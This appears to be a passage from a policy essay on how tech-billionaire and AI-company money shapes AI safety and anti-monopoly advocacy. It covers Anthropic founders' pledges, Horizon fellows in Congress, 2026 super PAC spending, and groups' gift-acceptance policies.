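| Anthropic's founders | Pledges worth about $37.8 billion in early 2026 | Own Anthropic shares |

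Moskovitz has promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. That removes most of his personal financial interest, but his charities will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

The founders' pledge creates the same link on a much larger scale. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges using an estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company, then worth $380 billion. On those holdings, every $100 billion added to Anthropic's value adds about $10 billion to the pledges:

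7 × 1.8% × 80% × $100 billion ≈ $10 billion

A law that cut Anthropic's value would also cut the money AI safety groups might receive from pledged donations. The pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as malaria prevention.

### The fellows in Washington

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped create and which started with a grant of nearly $3 million. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI.

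Besides funding the fellowship, Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, $15.5 million that year to the RAND Corporation, and $97 million to a technology centre at Georgetown University. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to fellows working on laws in which their funder had an interest, whatever they advised. The AI researcher Deborah Raji was concerned about the advice they were likely to give, fearing that a focus on extinction would push aside bias and privacy and that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

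Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing the fellows. But Bordelon found a 2022 document that promised to consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, though the document also said the programme valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy also argued that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups.

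Researchers at RAND were recommending licences that an Anthropic co-founder opposed, which weakens the charge that the network was working for Anthropic. The co-founder, Jack Clark, had said that June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic has since moved towards licensing.

Some of the ties have changed since 2023. Matheny left Anthropic's trust that December to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and the Open Philanthropy official left Anthropic's board in 2024. However, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and the husband of Anthropic's president, now works at Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. Journalists also kept asking about Horizon, for example in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

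Raji's fear about distraction has not come true for Blumenthal, who later co-sponsored a bill to keep AI companions away from children. Congress has passed no licensing law, so the network had less power than the headline suggested, though it may still have influenced what legislators proposed.

### The funders of Big Tech's critics

Critics of Big Tech also depend on technology fortunes. Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up, has funded the Open Markets Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped to found the Economic Security Project. Its Californian campaigning arm co-sponsored SB 1047 with the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, so people with Facebook money had backed organisations on both sides of that partnership.

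Stretton's test should apply here too. eBay competes with Amazon, and many groups Omidyar has funded want to restrain Amazon, so he could profit from their success if he still owns eBay shares. That doesn't prove the groups are wrong about Amazon, just as Moskovitz's Anthropic shares don't prove that AI safety groups are wrong about catastrophe.

Tech-billionaire funding is harder for the AI safety side to defend, partly because of its scale. In October 2025, Omidyar Network and nine other foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to make AI serve people better. That is $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026. Several of the largest AI safety donors have also invested in a company that AI safety groups want to regulate, while Omidyar's eBay fortune is less directly connected to frontier AI.

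### Election money in 2026

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and a federal law that overrides state ones, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors.

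The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It combines three super PACs with a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In April, Anthropic was its only publicly known donor.

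Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The first had been widely understood as election money, for example in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The restriction may make little difference, because if Public First Action would have spent $40 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gifts freed $40 million from other donors for campaigning. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

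The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-authored New York's RAISE Act. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost. Across the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats.

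High win rates can hide this kind of failure. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that a cryptocurrency network with the same strategy won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A super PAC can therefore look powerful by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway, and legislators may fear it as a result.

The results are also weak evidence about AI. Democrats won almost everywhere, so most Republicans backed by either network lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, likewise found AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, although they work for the Center for AI Safety and had an obvious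 reason to claim victory.

Some AI safety money came from companies, but AI safety groups and individual donors also spent $48 million during the election cycle, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). One of these groups, Guardrails Alliance, raised $11.7 million and has support from union members and AI safety researchers. It is one of the few cases where the two movements have shared a budget. Some Democrats complained that the group was opposing members of their party and could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

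### Has money changed anyone's position?

There is little public evidence that donors have made AI safety groups say things they did not believe, which would be the clearest form of influence. Bordelon gives no example of Open Philanthropy telling a fellow what to write. The Center for AI Safety took millions from a funder whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, then organised November's statement against Anthropic.

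Redwood Research, another Coefficient Giving grantee, helped investigate OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. That is weaker evidence of independence, since embarrassing OpenAI does not hurt Anthropic.

AI safety groups apparently stayed out of the court case over Google's stake in Anthropic. They may have feared offending donors, or they may have believed that antitrust was not their subject. A better test of donor influence will be whether groups that take money from Anthropic's staff campaign for advance notice of large AI investments, a measure Anthropic opposed in that case.

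### Which groups survive

Funding can change a movement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten groups have equal budgets, and five want to halt AI development while five want better testing. If a donor triples the budgets of the five that want testing, they will have three-quarters of the movement's money, and journalists and legislators will mostly hear from those groups' staff.

The evidence for this effect is better. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses it of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore has an interest as a disappointed applicant, and Coefficient Giving turns down many proposals, including ones it considers good. But a group that wants to stop Anthropic's work is unlikely to get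 much funding from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic, whatever their motives.

Karnofsky has argued for helping companies reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". He also noted that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer who owns no shares could still rely on donations from people who do.

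The anti-monopoly movement has had its own dispute over tech funding. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets programme at New America, praised the European Union for fining Google. The New York Times reported that Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, then complained to New America, which had received more than $21 million from Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation. Lynn's team had to leave within months, though New America denied that Google was the reason. Lynn did not change his views, and his Open Markets Institute survived because other donors, including Omidyar Network, supported it.

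### Damage to reputation

A gift can hurt a group even if it doesn't affect the group's work. In North Carolina, one campaign ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout simply for having an AI super PAC's support, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about technology companies' power, but it wanted Democrats to use that message and so had reason to present it as a success.

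The donors' behaviour is more convincing. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected. Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Critics don't always distinguish between the two networks. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts OpenAI and Anthropic together among donors who gave more than $180 million to political groups. Molly White told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). A consumer group that joined Public First's campaigns could therefore look like one company's ally against another. It would also lend credibility to the claim that catastrophe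 warnings serve companies.

### Groups that turn money down

Many organisations already have rules about whose money they take. Those for METR, Tarbell, Epoch AI and the last three groups below come from Transformer:

| Organisation | Policy |
| --- | --- |
| American Economic Liberties Project, AI Now Institute | No corporate money |
| Encode | No money from corporations or executives at top AI companies |
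| METR | No money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell, which publishes Transformer | No money from frontier developers or, at present, their employees |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI developers |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No published policy on gifts from frontier developers' staff, as of March 2026 |

METR has also declined donations that it thought would make it look less impartial. But as written, none of these policies would exclude a shareholder like Moskovitz, and a ban on corporate money would not exclude Omidyar.

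Transformer discloses in its own reporting that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so readers can take this into account when its journalists write about AI safety bills. Public examples of a group leaving a coalition because of a partner's donors are much harder to find.

Refusing money doesn't always prevent suspicion. David Sacks accused METR of being too close to Anthropic, even though METR takes no money from the company. His accusation was about personal ties and shared ideas, which a funding policy can do little to change.

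### What would make funding easier to trust

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but American law leaves large gaps. Public First Action can keep most of its donors secret. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Campaigners sometimes apply disclosure standards unevenly. Common Dreams reports that Demand Progress, a progressive group, launched the website AI Money Watch to track Leading the Future. The site would be more persuasive if it also tracked Public First.

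Disclosure should cover donors' shareholdings as well as their gifts, since what a donor owns may be the most important fact about them. Disclosure would help with reputation and perhaps with changed positions, but it would not help a group that nobody wanted to fund.

Limiting each donor's share of a research group's budget would reduce dependence more directly, but most groups would have to shrink because they couldn't raise enough from other donors. Coefficient Giving, for example, is giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year. If no donor could provide more than a quarter of its budget, Redwood would need about $105 million a year from other donors to keep the whole grant.

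Small donors are much better suited to funding campaigns than research. Replacing Redwood's grant would take 700,000 people giving $50 a year, which is more than the lower of Public Citizen's counts of its members and supporters. A campaign with a $2 million budget would need 40,000 such donors, which an established consumer group could plausibly find.

The two movements could therefore leave research funding as it is and apply stricter rules to their joint campaigns. A shared fund could disclose every gift above $1,000, refuse money from anyone with a large stake in a frontier developer, and limit each donor to a tenth of the budget. AI safety groups would have to turn away some of their richest supporters, and anti-monopoly groups would have to accept the one-tenth limit on money from Omidyar Network.
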